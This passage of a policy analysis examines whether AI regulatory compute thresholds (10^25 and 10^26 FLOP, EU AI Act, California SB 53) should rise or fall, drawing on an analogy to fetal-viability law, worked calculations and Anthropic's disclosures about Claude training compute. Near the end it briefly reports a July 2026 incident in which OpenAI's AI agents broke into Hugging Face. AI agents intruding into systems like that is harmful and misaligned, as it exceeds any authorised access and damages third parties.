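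These figures show that the link from loss to capability in Heim and Koessler's chain has weakened. Total compute may still predict capability better than pretraining loss does. A proper count of it should include reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't reflect, so o3's total may well have been higher than GPT-4o's. To find out whether total compute explains the 22 points, researchers would need the compute used in each training phase, which OpenAI has not published.

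Estimates of how much models have improved since a law was passed also depend on the measure used. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. According to 机器之心, growth in scores on the capability index did not speed up nearly as much.

### Where the comparison holds

Gestational age and training compute are both useful to lawmakers because they can be known in advance. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer has a rough idea of a model's compute three to twelve months before training, when it plans its hardware, and a reliable estimate in the last two weeks. But a developer can take the law into account when it decides how much compute to use, while gestational age increases at the same rate in every pregnancy.

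Compute is also an input, while viability is an outcome that doctors can observe only in groups. Of the 382 babies born alive at 24 weeks in EPICure, 26% went home, a rate nobody could have learned from one baby. A developer can state the compute of a single model without knowing anything about other models, but that number becomes informative about capability only after somebody has compared many models, and the evidence is thin. The study for the Joint Research Centre reproduces a chart of 231 language models built over several years, while training methods kept changing. EPICure covered 4,004 births in ten months, during which neonatal care hardly changed.

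AI evaluators can test an individual case more thoroughly than doctors can. A doctor can find out whether a fetus of 23 weeks would survive only by delivering it, which can be done only once. Evaluators can give the same model thousands of tasks, change the wording and try again. A direct test of the criterion is therefore a realistic option in AI law, at least after training, though it never was in abortion law.

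Capability evaluations give less definite results than survival records. Two hospitals using the same definition of survival will agree on whether a given baby met it, but a capability score depends on the questions and on how hard evaluators work to get good answers. The score can also rise after the model goes on sale. Recital 111 accepts that people may understand the full range of a model's capabilities better once customers are using it.

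The size of a change is also harder to interpret for AI than for viability. A rise in survival from 20% to 30% means that ten more babies in every hundred live, as does a rise from 30% to 40%. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has equal intervals like these. A gain of ten points on an index near 130 may be a larger or smaller improvement than ten points near 170, so the rate of progress depends partly on which measure an analyst picks. This matters a good deal to anyone calculating how far a threshold should move, though it would not matter for a law that depended only on whether a model was better than a reference model.

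The closest similarity is that survival records and model test results both tend to understate what is possible. When a baby born at 22 weeks dies without intensive care, doctors learn almost nothing about whether it could have survived with that care. Similarly, when a model fails a test, evaluators learn little about what it could do with better instructions or more time. Doctors at least know how many babies they treated, but evaluators have no comparable figure because they can't list the approaches that nobody has tried.

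### An AI equivalent of EPICure

EPICure was valuable because it included every birth in a defined place and period, applied the same definitions throughout and followed the survivors for years. Researchers then repeated much of it for 2006. A comparable study of AI would cover every model above a certain size trained in a given year. It would measure each model's compute by the same rule, give every model the same tests with the same time to reason, and publish the range of scores at each level of compute. It would also test the models again later to see what users had learned to do with them. If researchers repeated the study a year later with some of the same tests, legislators could see whether models trained with 10^25 FLOP had become more capable (*f* in the earlier notation).

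AI researchers could also run controlled experiments, which no neonatal researcher could. They could train two models with the same compute, one with a new method and one without it, and measure the difference. Erben and colleagues ask whether regulators should pay for such experiments, because the evidence is scarce and large experiments are too expensive for most researchers. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of $7 million for the computing in a 10^25 run, one pair of models would cost about $14 million, and a pair at California's threshold would cost ten times as much. Regulators would probably have to experiment on smaller models and hope that the results carried over to larger ones.

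The companies could produce the rest of the data most easily, but each would be reporting on itself. The figures from OpenAI and Anthropic are a welcome start, though they also show the problem with self-reporting, since nobody can put the two sets of losses on one scale. Epoch AI is independent and already scores models from many companies, but it has to estimate compute from what developers disclose and can test only the models they make available.

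Restricting a study to released models is a serious limitation. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's best released model scored 179.4 on the company's index, while a model it was using internally in November scored 186.3. A study of released models would have missed the more capable one, much as a survival rate based on admissions leaves out babies who died in the delivery room. Leaving out the internal model makes the technology look weaker, while leaving out those deaths makes survival look more likely.

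The EU's AI Office is best placed to begin. Providers of general-purpose models must keep records of their training compute and hand them over on request, and since August the Office has been able to evaluate models itself. It could collect the totals under one counting rule and commission outside researchers to run the tests. Its main weakness is that the duties apply only to models on the European market, and a company may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it.

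Independent evaluators working inside the companies could fill part of that gap. Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to admit them, and Kaplan wants them to test unreleased models. But that covers only two companies, whereas nearly every maternity unit in the country reported its births to EPICure, including the units with poor results. A comparable study of AI would also need reports from developers who have not volunteered.

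## Whether a compute threshold should go up or down

AI developers get more capability from each FLOP every year, and the leading developers also use more FLOP. A legislator who wants a compute threshold to keep up with technology could therefore argue for lowering it because methods have improved, or for raising it because training runs have grown. The choice depends on which models the threshold should cover.

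### What the threshold should follow

As before, *T* is the threshold and *c* is the capability at which duties should begin. Let *t* be the number of years since legislators chose the original threshold, *T₀*.

Suppose they worry about one dangerous capability, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems, and think it equally dangerous however cheaply a developer produces it. Then *c* is fixed. If better methods divide the compute needed for a given capability by *a* each year, the threshold should be

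*T(t) = T₀ / a^t*

This number falls for as long as methods improve. It is the closest match to the argument from viability in 1990.

The EU's legislators wanted to cover models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. If the largest training run takes *L₀* FLOP at the start and grows *g*-fold each year, and a model counts as advanced when it uses at least a share *k* of the largest run, the threshold should be

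*T(t) = k × L₀ × g^t*

A threshold set relative to other models' training compute rises for as long as training runs grow, so a model can drop below it without becoming less capable.

A regulator may also have to limit its workload. If its staff can examine *M* new models a year, and *N(T, t)* is the number of new models above *T* in year *t*, it needs the threshold at which

*N(T, t) = M*

If every developer's training runs grow at the same rate, this threshold rises at that rate too. If more companies also join the leaders, it has to rise faster.

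Erben and colleagues, in their study for the Joint Research Centre, give a further reason for raising the number. Society may adapt to a capability, for instance because other AI models help to defend against its misuse. Suppose the capability that society can safely handle grows each year as if developers had *s* times as much compute and no better methods. The threshold should then be

*T(t) = T₀ × (s / a)^t*

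If *s* equals *a*, the threshold stays where it is. So someone who wants to keep 10^25 indefinitely because it marks the right level of risk assumes that society adapts exactly as fast as methods improve.

### From mid-2023 to the end of 2026

The usual estimate for GPT-4, the largest model known in mid-2023, is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Suppose a legislature had set a threshold of 10^25 FLOP then and updated it continuously until the end of 2026.

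If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls sixfold each year, it falls by a factor of 6^3.5, or about 530, over three and a half years. Matching a 2023 model trained with 10^25 FLOP would then take 10^25 / 530, or about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, the factor is 3^3.5, or about 47, and matching the same model would take about 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

If training compute for the most advanced models grows 4.5-fold a year, the largest run would grow about 190-fold in 3.5 years (4.5^3.5), to about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. A threshold at a tenth of that would be about 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

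| Aim | Assumption | Mid-2023 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same capability as in 2023 | Efficiency gains of 6 times a year | 10^25 | 2 × 10^22 |
| Same capability as in 2023 | Efficiency gains of 3 times a year | 10^25 | 2 × 10^23 |
| At least a tenth of the largest run | Growth of 4.5 times a year | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^26 |
| At least half of the largest run | Growth of 4.5 times a year | 10^25 | 2 × 10^27 |

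The answers in the top and third rows differ by a factor of about 20,000, or about 1,800 with the slower efficiency gains. No plausible correction to the rates would make a fixed-capability threshold equal to a threshold for the leading models.

The bottom row matters because 10^25 was half of the largest run in mid-2023. To keep the law exactly as selective as it was then, a legislature would need to raise the threshold to about 2 × 10^27. If it instead set the threshold at a tenth of the largest run, it would widen the law while still raising the number.

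The fixed-capability threshold soon becomes impractical. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, the computing for a run of 2 × 10^22 FLOP costs about $14,000, which a university department or a determined hobbyist could afford. A run of that size also uses only a fifth of the 10^23 FLOP that the European Commission treats as a sign that a model is general-purpose. A threshold this low still matches the capability, but nobody could supervise everyone above it.

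The calculation assumes that both rates are constant, that every developer has the best methods, and that those methods help small models as much as large ones. Erben and colleagues think the last assumption probably holds, because developers can apply more efficient techniques to models of any size. The Claude figures discussed below cast doubt on the assumption that every developer has the best methods.

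### How good the rates are

The sixfold figure comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts models and benchmarks on a single scale, which allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 estimate by Ho and other researchers that the compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, a reduction of a little under threefold a year. Their range was five to 14 months, which corresponds to a yearly reduction of between 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold.

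The newer rate suits the purpose better, since legislators care about what models can do and loss has become a poor guide to that. Even the newer rate may already be too low. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, attributes much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms. He expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more algorithmic research, even if training runs hardly grow. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, covers these remarks.

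The LessWrong forum post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* proposes a rate ten times higher. A commenter objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Whoever matches such a model next will seem to have made an enormous advance. A 60-fold annual rate is also hard to believe as a long-run trend, because over three and a half years it would reduce 10^25 FLOP to about 6 × 10^18 FLOP, which one Nvidia A100 chip could perform in about five hours.

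But the commenter accepted that the compute needed for a capability does fall just after an inefficient model reaches it, and suggested treating this as a separate fact. If a legislature sets its threshold by the compute of the first model to reach a dangerous capability, and that model was wasteful, the threshold could be badly out of date within a year, after which the compute needed could fall much more slowly.

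The growth of training runs is better documented, at least for the past. Erben and colleagues report that compute for notable models rose four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, as developers bought more and faster chips and ran them for longer. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses a rate of 4.6-fold a year. The first model Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26 was Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025. The trend in the example passes 2 × 10^26 at about that time, so it was roughly right for the first year and a half.

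More recent evidence suggests a lower growth rate. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. If training runs had grown at that rate throughout, the largest would now be about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, and a tenth of that would be 1.3 × 10^26. Training runs may have grown faster than capacity, because developers can train for longer or connect several sites, but the 4 × 10^27 in the example is a projection that no company has confirmed.

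The starting figure matters less. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) puts the largest model of 2023 at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If that figure is for the end of 2023, three years of 4.5-fold annual growth gives 4.6 × 10^27 FLOP, close to the result of starting from the smaller run in mid-2023.

### How many models cross the threshold

Kumar and Manning expect that by the end of 2028 there will be between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. They give each range a 90% chance of containing the actual total. They also expect each year to add more models than the year before.

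On these figures, a tenfold increase in the threshold removes only about half of the models, because by 2028 most developers who can afford 10^25 FLOP will have gone well past it. A single increase to 10^26 would therefore ease the workload of the EU's AI Office for a while, but still leave it with many more models than it has now.

Epoch AI's projections, from May 2025, are for models above 10^26:

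| Scenario | By the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment levels off and few companies keep up | About 10 | 61 |
| Recent trends continue | About 30 | 235 |
| Investment booms and spreads to more companies | About 80 | 528 |

These forecasts cover only notable models that involve a new training run. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. Epoch AI also leaves out unannounced models. A regulator that counted every important variant could have many more to examine. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 existing models trained with over 10^25 FLOP.

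A threshold that moves with the largest training run captures a much steadier number of models each year. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 14 to 16 models a year will use at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run to date. Epoch AI, which uses a similar definition, expects 11 in 2030 if trends continue, but anywhere from 3 to 56 in its other scenarios. That range is wide because investment, as much as engineering, determines how many companies can keep training models close to the largest.

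### The advice to move to 10^26

Erben and colleagues recommended in 2025 that the EU raise its threshold to 10^26. They thought 10^25 would capture too many models, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk. They considered compute most useful for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and thought it gets steadily worse at identifying a fixed level of capability. Kumar and Manning's forecast of 14 to 16 models falls within that range.

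The study proposes two complementary ways to keep the threshold current. The first is to tie it to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of that run's compute, or to the general trend in the leading models. The second is for the regulator to review it twice a year with technical experts, considering how many models it captures, how much capability has improved and how much more efficient methods have become.

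The growth in training compute supports a twice-yearly schedule, though that may seem excessive for a law. At growth of 4.5-fold a year, the largest run doubles in about six months, and training runs catch up with a tenfold increase in the threshold in only about 18 months. In the worked example, a tenth of the largest run passed 10^26 in early 2026, so the study's recommended threshold would already be too low by its own rule.

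The review would be harder than the list of evidence suggests. The number of captured models and the efficiency of methods usually both increase in the same six months. The first is a reason to raise the threshold and the second is a reason to lower it, so the experts need to know which aim has priority. The study leaves policymakers to decide whether the EU wants early notice of what the leaders are building or wants to cover every model at a particular level of capability.

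Tying the threshold to the largest known run also gives one company too much influence over everyone else's duties. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the largest run, and a developer announces a run of 10^28 FLOP. The threshold would become 10^27, and a rival's model trained with 5 × 10^26 would immediately fall below it, though neither the model nor its users had changed. Using the trend across several leading models reduces this problem but still requires reliable compute figures, which most companies keep secret.

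### The case for raising it

Among EU governments, France and Germany favour a higher threshold. Both were wary of regulating AI models from the start. In November 2023 they joined Italy in proposing codes of conduct instead of binding duties for developers of large models, arguing that the risks came more from how people used AI than from the technology itself. Each country also had a company, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, that hoped to compete with the American leaders.

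There is a good argument for their position. If the largest run is now about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, a model at 10^25 uses one four-hundredth of that, and a legal presumption that such a model is among the most advanced is usually false. On this view, raising the threshold carries out the legislators' decision, because leaving it alone would extend the law to more models without a vote.

A company that catches up with where the leaders were three years ago also adds little danger. Anyone who wanted to misuse a model that capable could already get one elsewhere, often as a free download. The European company would have to pay for evaluations, incident reporting and stronger security, and the public would be hardly any safer. It could ask for an exemption, but only after it had committed its money, and it might be refused.

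Safety can also be a reason to raise the threshold. The AI Office has a limited number of people who can evaluate a model properly, and the time they spend on unremarkable models leaves less for the models most likely to do something new and dangerous. Someone who cares only about catastrophic risk could therefore vote for 10^26.

### The case for keeping or lowering it

A model does not become safer when somebody else trains a bigger one. If a model can help a novice attack a hospital's computers, the hospital is in no less danger once that model is no longer among the 20 largest. A threshold tied to the largest models will also keep rising even if all the leading developers are moving too fast.

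Even with the threshold held at 10^25 FLOP, the models below it have also become much more capable. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2026 is as capable as one that would have taken about 5 × 10^27 in mid-2023, or some 250 times the compute used to train GPT-4. If it improves threefold a year, the equivalent is about 5 × 10^26, still more than 20 times GPT-4's compute. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would multiply these equivalents by ten. Society may have adapted to some of this added capability, but supporters of an increase would need to show that it has adapted to as much as the higher threshold would allow.

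The two kinds of error also differ in severity. Catching a harmless model creates some paperwork for its developer, but missing a dangerous one may mean that people are hurt before anyone has tested it properly. A cautious legislator would accept many unnecessary notifications to avoid one such miss, as long as the staff who read them could keep up.

Anthropic has argued for a lower US threshold. According to IT之家, McCandlish described the 10^26 threshold that the company supported in California's SB 53 as a starting point, and said that since June 2026 it had recommended 10^25 for large developers' models. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most companies, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors and so would have more models between the two thresholds. This makes the recommendation more credible than one that would burden only rivals,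 though Anthropic's revenue also lets it afford compliance more easily than most companies.

A revenue test addresses much of David Sacks's serious objection that a threshold of 10^25 would burden smaller developers. If the heavier duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, as in California, a small company is exempt from them however low the compute threshold goes. Legislators can then set the compute threshold according to which models matter, using the revenue test to identify the companies that can afford to comply.

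The case for going below 10^25 is weaker. At some point between 10^25 and the 2 × 10^22 in the worked example, the number of models becomes unmanageable. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23, only 156 of which met its test of being notable. Legislators who want to control a fixed capability when it takes so little compute need other tools, such as rules about the use of models or better defences for likely victims.

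### Claude models below 10^26

Supporters of the 10^26 threshold assume that the most advanced models are the ones that take the most compute. The best evidence on this is Kaplan's December 2026 disclosure that most of that year's Claude models fell below 10^26, even though some of them advanced the frontier. Public estimates of their compute were typically too high.

According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post that cites a clarification from McCandlish, the figure includes reinforcement learning, which has become a large part of training. The post also quotes Anthropic's statement that many models "used considerably less" than 10^26.

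A model that advances the frontier is the clearest example of what the EU's legislators meant by high-impact capabilities. A presumption set at 10^26 would have missed several such models from one company in a single year. The threshold of 4 × 10^26 in the worked example is at least four times their training compute.

An innocent explanation for the disclosure is that Anthropic has better methods than its rivals. If a rival trains a model with 4 × 10^26 FLOP and Anthropic matches it with 10^26, Anthropic's methods are four times as efficient. The whole industry improves that much in about nine months if efficiency grows sixfold a year. So a company only nine months ahead in methods can match its rivals with a quarter of the compute, and its model will fall below a threshold based on their training runs. To cover that model, a regulator would have to divide the threshold by the company's efficiency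 advantage, which the regulator usually would not know.

The largest training runs may also be smaller than the trend suggests. Forecasters rely on public estimates for most companies, and if those estimates are as inflated as the ones for Anthropic were, fewer models are above 10^26 than Epoch AI or Kumar and Manning projected. That would weaken the complaint about workload, and a threshold tied to the largest run should then be lower than 4 × 10^26.

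Defenders of 10^26 can fairly point to the word "most". In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov wrote that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, having used more than 10^26. If so, the threshold would still cover the company's strongest models but miss its mid-sized ones. Kaplan also describes compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so the disclosure is no reason to stop measuring it.

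But a threshold that covers the best model in December can still have missed the one that was best in March. Some of the models below 10^26 advanced the frontier when Anthropic released them, and regulators know least about a new capability at that point. The recommendation was reasonable in 2025, when the first known model had only just passed 10^26, and Erben and colleagues wrote that their advice would probably have been different a year earlier. Given Kaplan's figures, a threshold of 10^26 no longer serves their purpose, though it would still shorten the AI Office's list.

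McCandlish goes further and says that relying on the 10^26 compute threshold alone left a real incident outside regulation. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, also reports that SB 53 did not apply. The threshold may not have been the only reason. Most of the critical safety incidents that SB 53 defines involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, so a break-in that injured nobody might not have had to be reported even with a threshold of 10^25.

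### Designating the exceptions

Erben and colleagues wrote that the threshold does not have to be perfect, because the Commission can designate a model that falls below it. This argument is strong for well-known models. When a company releases a model that beats its competitors, outside testers publish scores within days, so the Commission is very unlikely to miss it. If only a few such models appear each year, designating them individually would take less work than processing a hundred notifications from developers of ordinary models.

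The difficulty with designation is that the evidence for it comes only once the model exists, whereas developers know their compute in advance. By the time the Commission has read the scores, asked the company for comments and reached a decision, training is over and customers are using the product. The Commission might never notice a model that a company used only internally.

The Commission would also have to look for exceptions without the information that notification provides. It can ask a provider for its training records, but it first has to know that there is something to ask about. As developers become more efficient, more models become exceptions. If most of a leading company's models need individual designation, the threshold no longer sorts that company's models.

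In the United States the reply fails completely for now, because neither California nor New York allows officials to designate a model below 10^26. California may rely less on the threshold in future. In November 2026 the state published recommendations for baseline standards covering all AI companies and for independent testing throughout training (summarised in Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If the legislature adopted them for every developer, much less would depend on the compute threshold than does today.

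Separating notification from the more expensive duties, in line with the two-stage filter that Heim and Koessler recommend, would also reduce the disagreement. A regulator could keep the 10^25 threshold for a short notification and reserve the expensive duties for models that perform close to the leading models on tests. The French and German concern about cost applies mainly to those duties, while the concern about missing efficient models applies mainly to the notification.

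Even a 10^25 notification threshold would eventually miss a developer that trained efficiently enough. Regulators could also use a developer's record, which, like planned compute, is known before training starts. If a developer's last model matched the leading models, a regulator can reasonably expect the next one to do so, and could require notice of it at any amount of compute. This rule would miss a newcomer whose first model was exceptional, so the Commission would still need its power to designate. But the rule would have given regulators advance notice of most of the Claude models that a 10^26 threshold misses.
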